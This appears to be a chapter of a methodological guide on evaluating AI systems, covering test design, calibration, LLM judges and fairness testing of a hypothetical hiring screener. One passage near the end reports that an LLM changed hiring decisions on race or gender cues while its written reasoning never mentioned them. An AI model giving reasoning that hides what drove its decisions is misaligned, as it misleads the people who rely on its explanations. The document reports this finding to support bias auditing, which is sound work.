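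Testers must also decide what counts as one case. At Michigan, 13% of the patients flagged by the second Epic model developed sepsis at some point in their stay. The model rescores patients every 15 minutes, however, and when Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately, only 2% were followed by sepsis within four hours. The 2% figure would be more informative to a nurse who has to answer every alert. For the screener, one person may apply for five jobs, so testers must choose whether to count people or applications.

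### Drawing the test set

A test set should resemble the cases the system will meet. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) suggests stratified sampling, in which testers divide the population into subgroups and draw from each in proportion to its size. If 60% of the employer's applications are for warehouse jobs, 1,200 of the 2,000 test cases should be too. The paper also recommends boundary cases, such as an applicant with exactly the minimum experience, and test data from a later period than the training data.

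Proportional sampling can leave too few cases of a rare type. If 2% of applications arrive as scanned paper forms, a test set of 2,000 will contain only 40 scans. The testers could collect 200 scans instead and report their error rate separately. They would then give scans a weight of 2% in the overall error rate so that the extra cases don't distort it.

The mix of easy and hard cases also affects the score. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, whose cases are harder to classify. An employer could similarly inflate the screener's score by including hundreds of applications that no recruiter would consider. But if the employer has deleted the files of everyone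 it rejected, it can't test how the tool treats the people the tool is most likely to turn away.

### Labelling the cases

If a test uses recruiters' past decisions as labels because they already exist, it counts as an error any good applicant the tool advances whom a recruiter overlooked. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their sepsis labels, which count only patients for whom doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics and so miss untreated sepsis.

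It is better to have at least two people label each application afresh, following written guidelines and without seeing the tool's score or each other's answers. Their agreement shows how clear the definition is. Raw agreement exaggerates this, since two people guessing at random would sometimes agree, so testers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

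Suppose two recruiters label the same 200 applications, agree on 170 (85%), and each call 40% of applicants qualified. By chance, they would both say "qualified" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both say "not qualified" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

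The 30 disputed applications are worth reading one by one. If half of them are disputed over whether a driving licence that expires next month counts as current, the guidelines need another sentence, and the recruiters should relabel those cases. A third person can settle the rest. Some labels will still be wrong. If 5% are, a perfect tool will score only 95%.

### Keeping test cases out of training

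Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the system before the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* compares this to a student receiving the questions before an exam.

Public test sets are the most likely to have appeared in a model's training data, because LLM developers train on much of the public internet. NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses unseen data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The employer's applications are private, but the supplier may have used some of them to adjust the product, so the testers should ask. They should also keep all of one person's applications in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the training data may contain a near-identical version of a CV in the test set.

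Testers can cause leakage themselves. If they run the test, reword the prompt to fix the mistakes and run the same test again, the second score will be too high, because they have fitted the prompt to those cases. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of cases for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand, though it says the number of cases in each set matters more than the percentages. Splitting 2,000 applications this way would leave only 400 to 600 for the final test, so the screener's testers keep all 2,000 for it and collect another 500 for tuning.

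### Why overall accuracy can mislead

When the condition sought is rare, a system can be right most of the time without being any use. The counts from the 2021 Michigan study show this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model was right about 30,618 of the 38,455 stays (843 + 29,775), an overall accuracy of 79.6%. If the hospital had never raised an alert, overall accuracy would have been higher, at 93.4%, because 35,903 of the stays were without sepsis.

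Recall and precision describe the model better. Its recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971). NAAIMES's guidance notes that recall might come first for a hiring tool meant to avoid missing strong candidates, and precision for one meant to filter out weak ones.

Precision falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the model is just as good at telling who has it. AUROC does not, so a model with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Of the four health systems in the 2026 study, the one with the highest AUROC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but a higher precision, 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

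In the screener's test set, 800 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, so a tool that rejected everyone would be right 60% of the time. The screener's accuracy of 85.1% is well above that. For a specialist post where 3% of applicants qualify, a tool that rejected everyone would be right 97% of the time and would clear an 85% pass mark.

### Setting the decision threshold

Lowering the screener's threshold lets through more applicants, both qualified and unqualified. Suppose a lower threshold would cut its 134 wrongful rejections to 80 but raise its 164 wrongful advances to 330. Recruiters would see 54 more qualified applicants but also have to read 166 more unsuitable applications, about three for each qualified applicant gained. The lower threshold is better if the employer considers a wrongful rejection more than about three times as bad as reading an unsuitable application. The supplier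 can't make that judgement, and the employer should take into account that most of the harm from a wrongful rejection falls on the applicant. The testers try out thresholds on the tuning cases and fix one before the final test.

If the scores are true probabilities, the threshold follows directly from the costs:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

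If wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is three times as bad as reading an unqualified applicant's application, the tool should advance anyone whose chance of being qualified is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

This only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that of the applicants given a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% are. Many scores aren't calibrated; Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the Epic model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score would change the calibration but not the ranking, so the AUROC would stay the same.

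The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the cases into groups by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of cases that were positive, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a version for AI systems that mark other systems' answers. In symbols:

calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |average score − share positive|

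Testers often use ten groups, but two are enough to show the method. The screener rejected 1,170 applicants, of whom 134 (11.5%) were qualified, and advanced 830, of whom 666 (80.2%) were qualified. Suppose the average score was 20% among those rejected and 90% among those advanced. These averages exceed the qualified shares by 8.5 and 9.8 points, or about 9 points when weighted by group size, so the employer should not read the scores as probabilities.

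A low calibration error can also be misleading. Dutta and colleagues measured an error of 0.05, or five percentage points, under the definition of sepsis on which the model did best, but only 2.9% of the patients had sepsis by that definition. A tool that gave every applicant a score of 40% would be perfectly calibrated on the screener's test set, but its scores would not help recruiters choose between applicants.

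### Fixing the pass mark

Evaluators have to set the pass mark before they see the results, because once the tool has scored 83%, it is easy to find reasons why 83% is good enough. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their plan before testing starts. Evaluators also need to justify the pass mark, for example by having recruiters process the same applications in the usual way and requiring the tool to do at least as well.

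Suppose the employer chose 85%. The screener got 1,702 of 2,000 right, or 85.1%, but another 2,000 applications would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share correct and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.851 and n = 2,000, the margin is 1.6 points and the interval runs from about 83.5% to 86.7%. The estimate meets the pass mark, but the lower end of the interval falls below it.

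The employer's written rule has to specify what 85% means, because the result depends on it. The screener passes if the best estimate of its accuracy must be at least 85%. It fails if the employer must be confident that its true accuracy is at least 85%, which would have required about 1,730 correct answers. The stricter rule makes sense for a tool that turns people down for jobs, because under the looser one, a tool whose true accuracy is slightly below 85% will pass almost half the time.

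Testers can rearrange the formula to find how many cases they need:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

For a margin of one point either way, this gives 3.84 × 0.851 × 0.149 ÷ 0.0001, or about 4,900 applications. Halving the margin takes four times as many. If the tool's true accuracy is 85.1%, showing that it exceeds 85% is impractical, because a margin of a tenth of a point would take about 487,000 applications. The employer would do better to improve the tool or reconsider the pass mark. It should not keep adding cases until the result passes, since each extra check gives a poor tool another chance to pass by luck.

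Each type of error has its own interval, based only on the relevant cases. The screener's true positive rate is 666 out of 800, or 83.3%, with an interval from 80.7% to 85.8%, so it would meet a pass mark of 80% even at the lower end. Its false positive rate is 164 out of 1,200, or 13.7%, with an interval from 11.7% to 15.6%, so it would be unclear whether the screener meets a limit of 15%. Separate results for women and men rest on fewer cases and have even wider margins of error.

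### What the margin covers

The formula assumes that the test cases represent a larger population. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The formula suits the wider range but gives too large an interval for the fixed set. An employer wants accuracy on the wider range because it cares about next year's applicants.

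If testers run each of the 2,000 applications five times, they have 10,000 outputs but still only 2,000 applications, and entering 10,000 in the formula would make the margin of error much too small. They should average the five results for each application, then divide the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of 2,000 and multiply by 1.96. The repeats narrow the margin only by averaging out inconsistencies in the tool's answers to the same application.

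NIST found large differences in consistency between tasks. A set of LLMs averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical validity. On the table problems, they were more consistent when given the same question repeatedly, but their results varied more from one question to the next. Running each question more times would therefore help more with the logic test, while adding questions would help more with the table test. NIST also used results from 22 leading LLMs to try a method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. This method often gave narrower intervals but required further assumptions. It can also help testers find faulty questions.

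If the same people sent in several of the 2,000 applications, those applications are not independent, and the interval should also allow for that. Dutta and colleagues did this for patients who came to hospital more than once. No interval allows for wrong labels, leaked test cases or a test set that doesn't resemble the real applicants, and a larger sample won't fix those faults.

### Scoring systems that write text

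Suppose the screener also writes a short summary of each application for the recruiter. Testers first need to define an error in these summaries. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) defines an error as any output that contradicts authoritative sources or omits critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. Here, the authoritative source is the application.

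A rubric turns such a definition into a set of marks, each with explicit criteria. A summary might get 0 if it states anything false, 1 if it is true but leaves out an essential requirement, and 2 if it is true and complete. Two recruiters can then mark the same summaries independently, and the testers can calculate kappa as before. Testers may need to revise the rubric after seeing some early outputs, which should come from the tuning cases.

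People can't easily mark thousands of summaries, so many teams have another LLM do it. NAAIMES advises them to check the LLM's marks against human marks on a representative sample. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, includes such a check. The researchers had two LLMs, one each from DeepSeek and Anthropic, mark the same 3,000 answers. One researcher then marked all 252 answers on which the LLMs disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing the LLMs' marks. With the two groups weighted by their share of the 3,000 answers, DeepSeek's model agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of answers and Anthropic's on 90.0%.

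The two judges agreed with the human almost equally often, but switching from DeepSeek's model to Anthropic's raised the scores by four to fifteen points, because DeepSeek's tended to be stricter than the human and Anthropic's more lenient. The study's main comparisons came out the same way under both judges. However, a product with a fixed pass mark of 85% might have failed with one judge and passed with the other, so testers should specify the judge along with the pass mark.

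Some teams combine several judges. In the worked example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a panel of three LLMs, each given four different prompts, agreed with trained raters of language learners at least as well as the raters agreed with one another. The panel's reliability was 0.93 when the three LLMs were treated as a sample of possible LLM judges, and 0.98 when the claim covered only those three. A tester who quotes the higher figure needs to check the panel again after replacing any of the three LLMs.

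### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its score. Suppose it accepts 1,680 of the screener's 2,000 summaries, or 84%. Recruiters check a random 200 of them, with these results (invented data):

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accurate summary | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Inaccurate summary | 6 | 14 | 20 |

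The judge's sensitivity, the share of accurate summaries it accepts, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of inaccurate ones it rejects, is 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from medical screening:

true accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.60, or 90%, so the raw score of 84% was six points too low. If only 60% of the summaries were accurate, the judge would accept about 66%. With these error rates, the raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above, so a judge tends to make good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

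The correction has its own margin of error, because the testers have only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' basic variance formula gives a margin of about eight points either way. The 200 human marks alone also give 90%, with a margin of about four points, so the employer would do better to ignore this judge. A judge with 98% sensitivity and 95% specificity would cut the margin to about three points and be worth using. Teams should do this calculation before assuming that 2,000 machine-marked answers give a more precise estimate than 200 human-marked ones.

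An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the figure given by the human marks and uses the judge only to adjust it. If the judge accepted 84% of the 200 checked summaries but 82% of all 2,000, the checked ones were probably a little better than the rest, so the method lowers the human figure by part of the difference, and by only a small part if the judge is poor.

Lee and colleagues prefer their formula partly because it still works when the test cases differ from the ones people checked, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That would let a team check its judge once and reuse the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the error rates can change when the judge marks a different model's answers. Fiedler scores a judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge gets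 1 and a useless one gets 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when marking one small LLM's answers and 0.09 when marking another's. Using a single correction for both LLMs made the better one look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

Fiedler advises measuring the judge separately on each model before applying the same correction to them. If the screener's supplier installs a new LLM, the recruiters will need to mark a fresh sample of its summaries.

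## Fairness testing across protected groups

The hypothetical screener makes the correct decision for 85.0% of men and 85.3% of women, so a tester who compared only accuracy would find nothing wrong. Yet it advances 45.3% of the men and 35.8% of the women. Correct rejections and correct advances count equally toward accuracy, so two groups can have similar accuracy even when one gets far fewer interviews.

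To test for fairness, testers choose the groups to compare, find out who belongs to each, and calculate a measure that fits the possible harm. They then check whether chance could explain any gap between groups and look for the cause. If they correct the tool, they test it again.

### Choosing the groups

The groups to test depend partly on where the employer recruits. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) asks employers to keep records by sex and by five racial and ethnic groups. Its guidelines don't cover age or disability, which fall under other US laws. EU equality law covers both, along with religion and sexual orientation, so an employer recruiting in both Dublin and Denver needs to test for all of these.

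Testers also need to look at groups defined by two or more characteristics, such as older women. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and advances 40 younger men, 60 older men, 60 younger women and 40 older women. It advances half of the men, half of the women and half of each age group, yet an older woman is only two-thirds as likely to advance as an older man.

### Finding out who belongs to each group

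The simplest way to learn who belongs to a group is to ask applicants on a voluntary form hidden from both the recruiters and the tool, though some won't answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that American health plans lack the race and ethnicity of most members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) points out that missing answers are often not random, so the people who do answer may not represent the rest. Missing answers also weakened New York's published bias audits.

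Sometimes the law prevents an organisation from asking. American lenders generally can't collect an applicant's race except for mortgages, so they and their regulators estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

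P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The left side is the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in that area. The denominator adds up the same product over every group r′.

In a hypothetical country with two groups, 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are White. An applicant with that surname lives in an area where 0.01% of the country's Black people and 0.04% of its White people live. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.6 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.0004), or 27%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group, which is wrong wherever relatives live near one another.

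*Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that labelling each applicant with their most probable race can make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. It proposes using the probabilities as weights instead, so that an applicant with an estimated 73% chance of being White and 27% chance of being Black counts as 0.73 of a White person and 0.27 of a Black one. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) also replaces labels with probabilities when comparing an AI system's results across groups. Weights can still give the wrong gap if the system being tested treats the groups differently within the same neighbourhood.

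Wrong group labels usually shrink a measured gap because they mix the groups. Suppose a tool selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.80. If 10% of the people labelled A belong to B, 30% of those labelled B belong to A, and the mislabelled people are typical of their true groups, the measured rates become 49% and 43%, and the ratio rises to 0.88. Xin and colleagues compared estimated with self-reported race for voters in North Carolina, using car insurance prices for the voters' postcodes. The errors varied with each area's racial mix and economic conditions, and could enlarge a gap as well as shrink it. They warn that high overall accuracy in guessing race does not prevent these distortions.

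An estimate also creates a record of someone's likely ethnicity without that person's knowledge. In the EU, this record probably counts as special-category data, so Article 4a of the AI Act would restrict its use. The employer should first try asking for ethnicity on a voluntary form, and should keep any estimates away from the people who make hiring decisions.

### Choosing a measure by the harm at stake

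Fairness measures compare rates from the confusion table. The screener's results are:

| Rate | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | people advanced ÷ everyone in the group | 45.3% | 35.8% |
| True positive rate | qualified people advanced ÷ all qualified people | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| False positive rate | unqualified people advanced ÷ all unqualified people | 15.0% | 11.9% |
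| Precision | qualified people advanced ÷ all people advanced | 81.3% | 78.3% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the usual names for three fairness criteria. Statistical parity means equal selection rates across groups, predictive parity means equal precision, and error rate balance means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

The screener does the most harm to the qualified people it rejects, so the employer should look first at the true positive rate. The tool wrongly rejected 20% of qualified women and 15% of qualified men. At the men's rate, it would have rejected 42 of the 280 qualified women instead of 56.

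When a system flags people for something unwelcome, false positives do more harm than false negatives. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, flagged welfare applications for investigation, and a police face search can lead officers to an innocent person. Testers would therefore start with the false positive rate.

Precision matters when the people using a system's selections treat them all as equally reliable. If most of the men on the shortlist were qualified and most of the women weren't, recruiters might come to distrust the women, including the qualified ones. The selection rate shows who gets the interviews, and because it needs no labels, it is still meaningful when nobody trusts the labels.

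### Could the gap be due to chance?

Testers can check a gap between two groups with a z-test:

z = (rate₁ − rate₂) ÷ √(q × (1 − q) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people used to calculate the two rates, and q is the rate for both groups combined. If the true rates were equal, only one sample in 20 would give a z above 1.96 or below −1.96, so testers call such a result significant at the 5% level.

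For the selection rates, z is 0.0958 ÷ √(0.415 × 0.585 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)), or about 4.3. A gap that large would arise by chance roughly once in 50,000 samples. For the true positive rates, only the 520 qualified men and 280 qualified women count, and z is 1.8, which is not significant. The gaps in false positive rate (z = 1.5) and precision (z = 1.0) are not significant either.

A gap that isn't significant may still be real. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in true positive rates runs from about −0.6 to 10.6 points, so qualified women may face no disadvantage or one twice as large as the test measured. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between rates a and b, testers need about this many qualified people in each group:

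n = 7.84 × [a × (1 − a) + b × (1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

With rates of 85% and 80%, n is about 900. Since 35% of the women are qualified, the employer would need about 2,600 women in its test set instead of 800. The current test would miss a true five-point gap more than half the time.

American employers also use the four-fifths rule, under which the EEOC generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The screener's impact ratio is 35.8 ÷ 45.3, or 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold. Selecting five more women would have raised it above 0.8. The ratio's confidence interval, about 0.71 to 0.88, excludes equal selection rates (a ratio of 1) but includes values on both sides of the threshold.

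Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the EEOC itself has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that it misses many cases of discrimination and wrongly flags fair practices a substantial share of the time. If ten of 20 men and seven of 20 women advance, the ratio is 0.70, below the rule's 0.80 threshold, but z is only about 1. With 100,000 of each, rates of 50% and 49% give a ratio of 0.98, which passes, but a z of 4.5. The EEOC's guidelines allow for both situations because they also consider statistical significance and whether the gap matters in practice. Testers should report the ratio together with the gap in percentage points and its confidence interval.

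### Small groups and many comparisons

Suppose 80 of the 800 women belong to one ethnic minority, and the screener advances 24 of the 30 who are qualified. Their true positive rate is 80%, the same as for all women, but the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The z-test is also unreliable with numbers this small. Fisher's exact test is a better choice because it calculates the probability directly.

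Splitting the test set by two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands would give 36 groups with an average of 56 people each, about 22 of them qualified. Comparing 35 of the groups with the remaining one at the 5% significance level would produce one or two false alarms on average, even if the tool treated everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.14% here, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect.

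The four-fifths rule has another weakness when there are many groups, because it compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and a small group can have the highest rate by chance. If the tool advances seven people from a group of ten, the reference rate becomes 70% and even the men's impact ratio drops to 0.65.

Testers can limit these problems by naming a few main comparisons in advance and treating results from the others as tentative until they are checked on new applications. They can also collect extra cases from small groups or combine several years of records, which the EEOC's guidelines permit. If a group is still too small, testers should report the counts and state that the test was inconclusive.

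### What a gap shows about discrimination

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and it can be unlawful even without intent. As National Law Review explains, comparing rates between groups is a statistical method, not a third kind of discrimination. The results can support either claim.

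*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) describes the statute's three steps for a disparate impact claim. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice caused the impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

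The gap in the screener's selection rates supports the applicant's case at the first step but doesn't establish its cause. An employer with good accuracy results could still defend the tool at the second step. The true positive rates are more direct evidence of whether the tool treats equally qualified people alike, but here they are inconclusive.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) may soon rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government, called the guidelines unconstitutional on the grounds that they push employers towards decisions based on race. It also argued that an employer needs only a rational business purpose to defend a practice. The opinion does not bind the courts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a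 proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers would remain liable for disparate impact without the guidelines. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a federal judge's ruling in California, also in June 2026, that the software company Workday must face a class action. The claimants allege that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If an American employer stops comparing selection rates because the rule has gone, claimants may still compare them.

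### Why the measures conflict

Nobody can make all these measures equal when the groups differ in their share of qualified people, except in special cases. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a group has N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified. TPR is the true positive rate, so the tool correctly advances N × p × TPR people. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. For every PPV qualified people the tool advances, it also advances 1 − PPV unqualified ones, so the number of false positives is N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate, FPR:

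FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova uses this identity. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never advances an unqualified person, in which case both rates are zero.

In the screener's test set, the proportion of qualified applicants, p, is 43.3% for men and 35.0% for women. If the supplier raised the women's true positive rate to 85% and their precision to 81.25%, to match the men's, the women's false positive rate would be 10.6% (0.538 × 0.231 × 0.85), against 15% for men. An unqualified man would then have a better chance of an interview than an unqualified woman. If the supplier matched both error rates instead, the women's precision would fall to 75%. To match the selection rates, the tool would have to advance 363 women, of whom at most 280 could be qualified.

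Chouldechova's example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups, and both were right about the figures. In the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so a score that was equally precise for both groups could not also have equal error rates.

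One way to choose a fairness metric is by the harm it measures. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk score. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rates were 40% and 20% and a high score added two years, these defendants would serve almost five months longer on average in the worse-off group, even if precision were equal across groups. The same reasoning prioritizes the true positive rate for the screener, because a qualified applicant gains nothing from the precision of the shortlist.

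Another reply is to question whether p is measured correctly. COMPAS's test data can include only offences the authorities knew about, and the screener's labels record only recruiters' judgments. Suppose a review finds that recruiters marked 60 women unqualified because of a career break, although the job doesn't require unbroken employment. The screener had rejected 54 of them. With the labels corrected, 340 women are qualified and the tool advanced 230 of them, so their true positive rate drops from 80% to 68%. The share of women who are qualified rises to 42.5%, close to the men's 43.3%. This removes most of the conflict between the measures, and a difference in qualification rates no longer justifies the selection gap.

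The identity rules out exact equality, but an employer can still limit the gaps between groups on several measures at once, such as three percentage points for true positive rates and five for false positive rates. It still has to decide which measure matters more if the limits conflict. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and someone accountable for the decision should make it and record the reasons.

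### Looking for the cause

Testers should first break the results down by job, since pooling jobs can create a gap that exists in none of them. The screener's totals could have come from these figures (invented data):

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 465 of 900 (51.7%) | 155 of 300 (51.7%) |
| Office | 79 of 300 (26.3%) | 131 of 500 (26.2%) |
| Total | 544 of 1,200 (45.3%) | 286 of 800 (35.8%) |

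Here the tool advances men and women at the same rate for each job. The overall gap arises because more women apply for office jobs, where fewer applicants succeed. The employer would have no gap to correct within either job, though it might ask why so few women apply for warehouse jobs.

If the gap is instead about the same within each job, testers can estimate how much of it comes from the labels. If the tool had advanced qualified and unqualified women at the same rates as qualified and unqualified men, 39.5% of women would have gone forward (0.35 × 0.85 + 0.65 × 0.15). So 5.8 points of the 9.6-point gap come from the smaller share of women labelled qualified and 3.8 from the tool's different error rates, which means the employer needs to check both the labels and the tool.

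Testers can also read the applications of the 56 qualified women and 78 qualified men whom the tool rejected. If career breaks are common among the women, testers can add a break to some men's applications and remove it from some women's, then run them again. Lower scores with a break would show that the tool penalises breaks. The employer would then have to show that the job justifies the penalty.

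### Paired tests of language models

In a paired test of an LLM, testers give it prompts that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compare the answers. Economists have long sent employers job applications matched in the same way. Testers can put any name on any application they give an LLM, so they don't run short of people from small groups.

Gao and colleagues, who work in finance, gave 14 LLMs 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The LLM had to answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Only pairs with different answers carry information about the gap, so Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

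χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black candidate did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. A field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points.

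None of the 13 newer LLMs significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those gaps were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. In a parallel test on gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer LLMs tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The study has only one LLM from 2023, so it provides little evidence about differences between generations, but it does show that an employer can't assume which group an LLM will favour.

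The prompts also gave only the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, with no description of the work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps close to zero when they used simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

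Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the realistic prompts, the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the group cue changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

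These models are no longer current, and the prompts still usually lacked a full job description. But the tests show that a result of zero from a bare prompt is weak evidence about a tool with a long one. GPT-5.4-mini's clean result came from a bare prompt. The employer should run its pairs through the whole screener, with the real instructions, job descriptions and threshold, and repeat some identical applications to see how often the answer changes by chance.

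Test results can also depend on which output is measured. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five LLMs to estimate a salary. Every LLM gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it played a recruiter or a senior expert. LLMs that favour women when choosing whom to call may therefore still suggest lower pay for them, so a tester who checked only one of these outputs could miss bias in the other.

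The two versions also differed in wording. For example, the female version used "empathetic" and the male version used "decisive". Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to test the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of LLM and role they tried. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, and accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect. When a test changes several cues at once and finds an effect, a second test is needed to identify which cues caused it. Names also suggest class and nationality, so testers should use many names for each group.

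Castleman also ran paired tests on equally qualified candidates. A sound screener should decline to choose between them or, if forced to choose, pick candidates from each group about half the time. Many LLMs did not reliably decline, and some favoured Black candidates and women for software engineering jobs. When one candidate is better qualified, testers can check whether the tool passes over that candidate more often when she is a woman. This test comes closer to measuring the harm the employer cares about.

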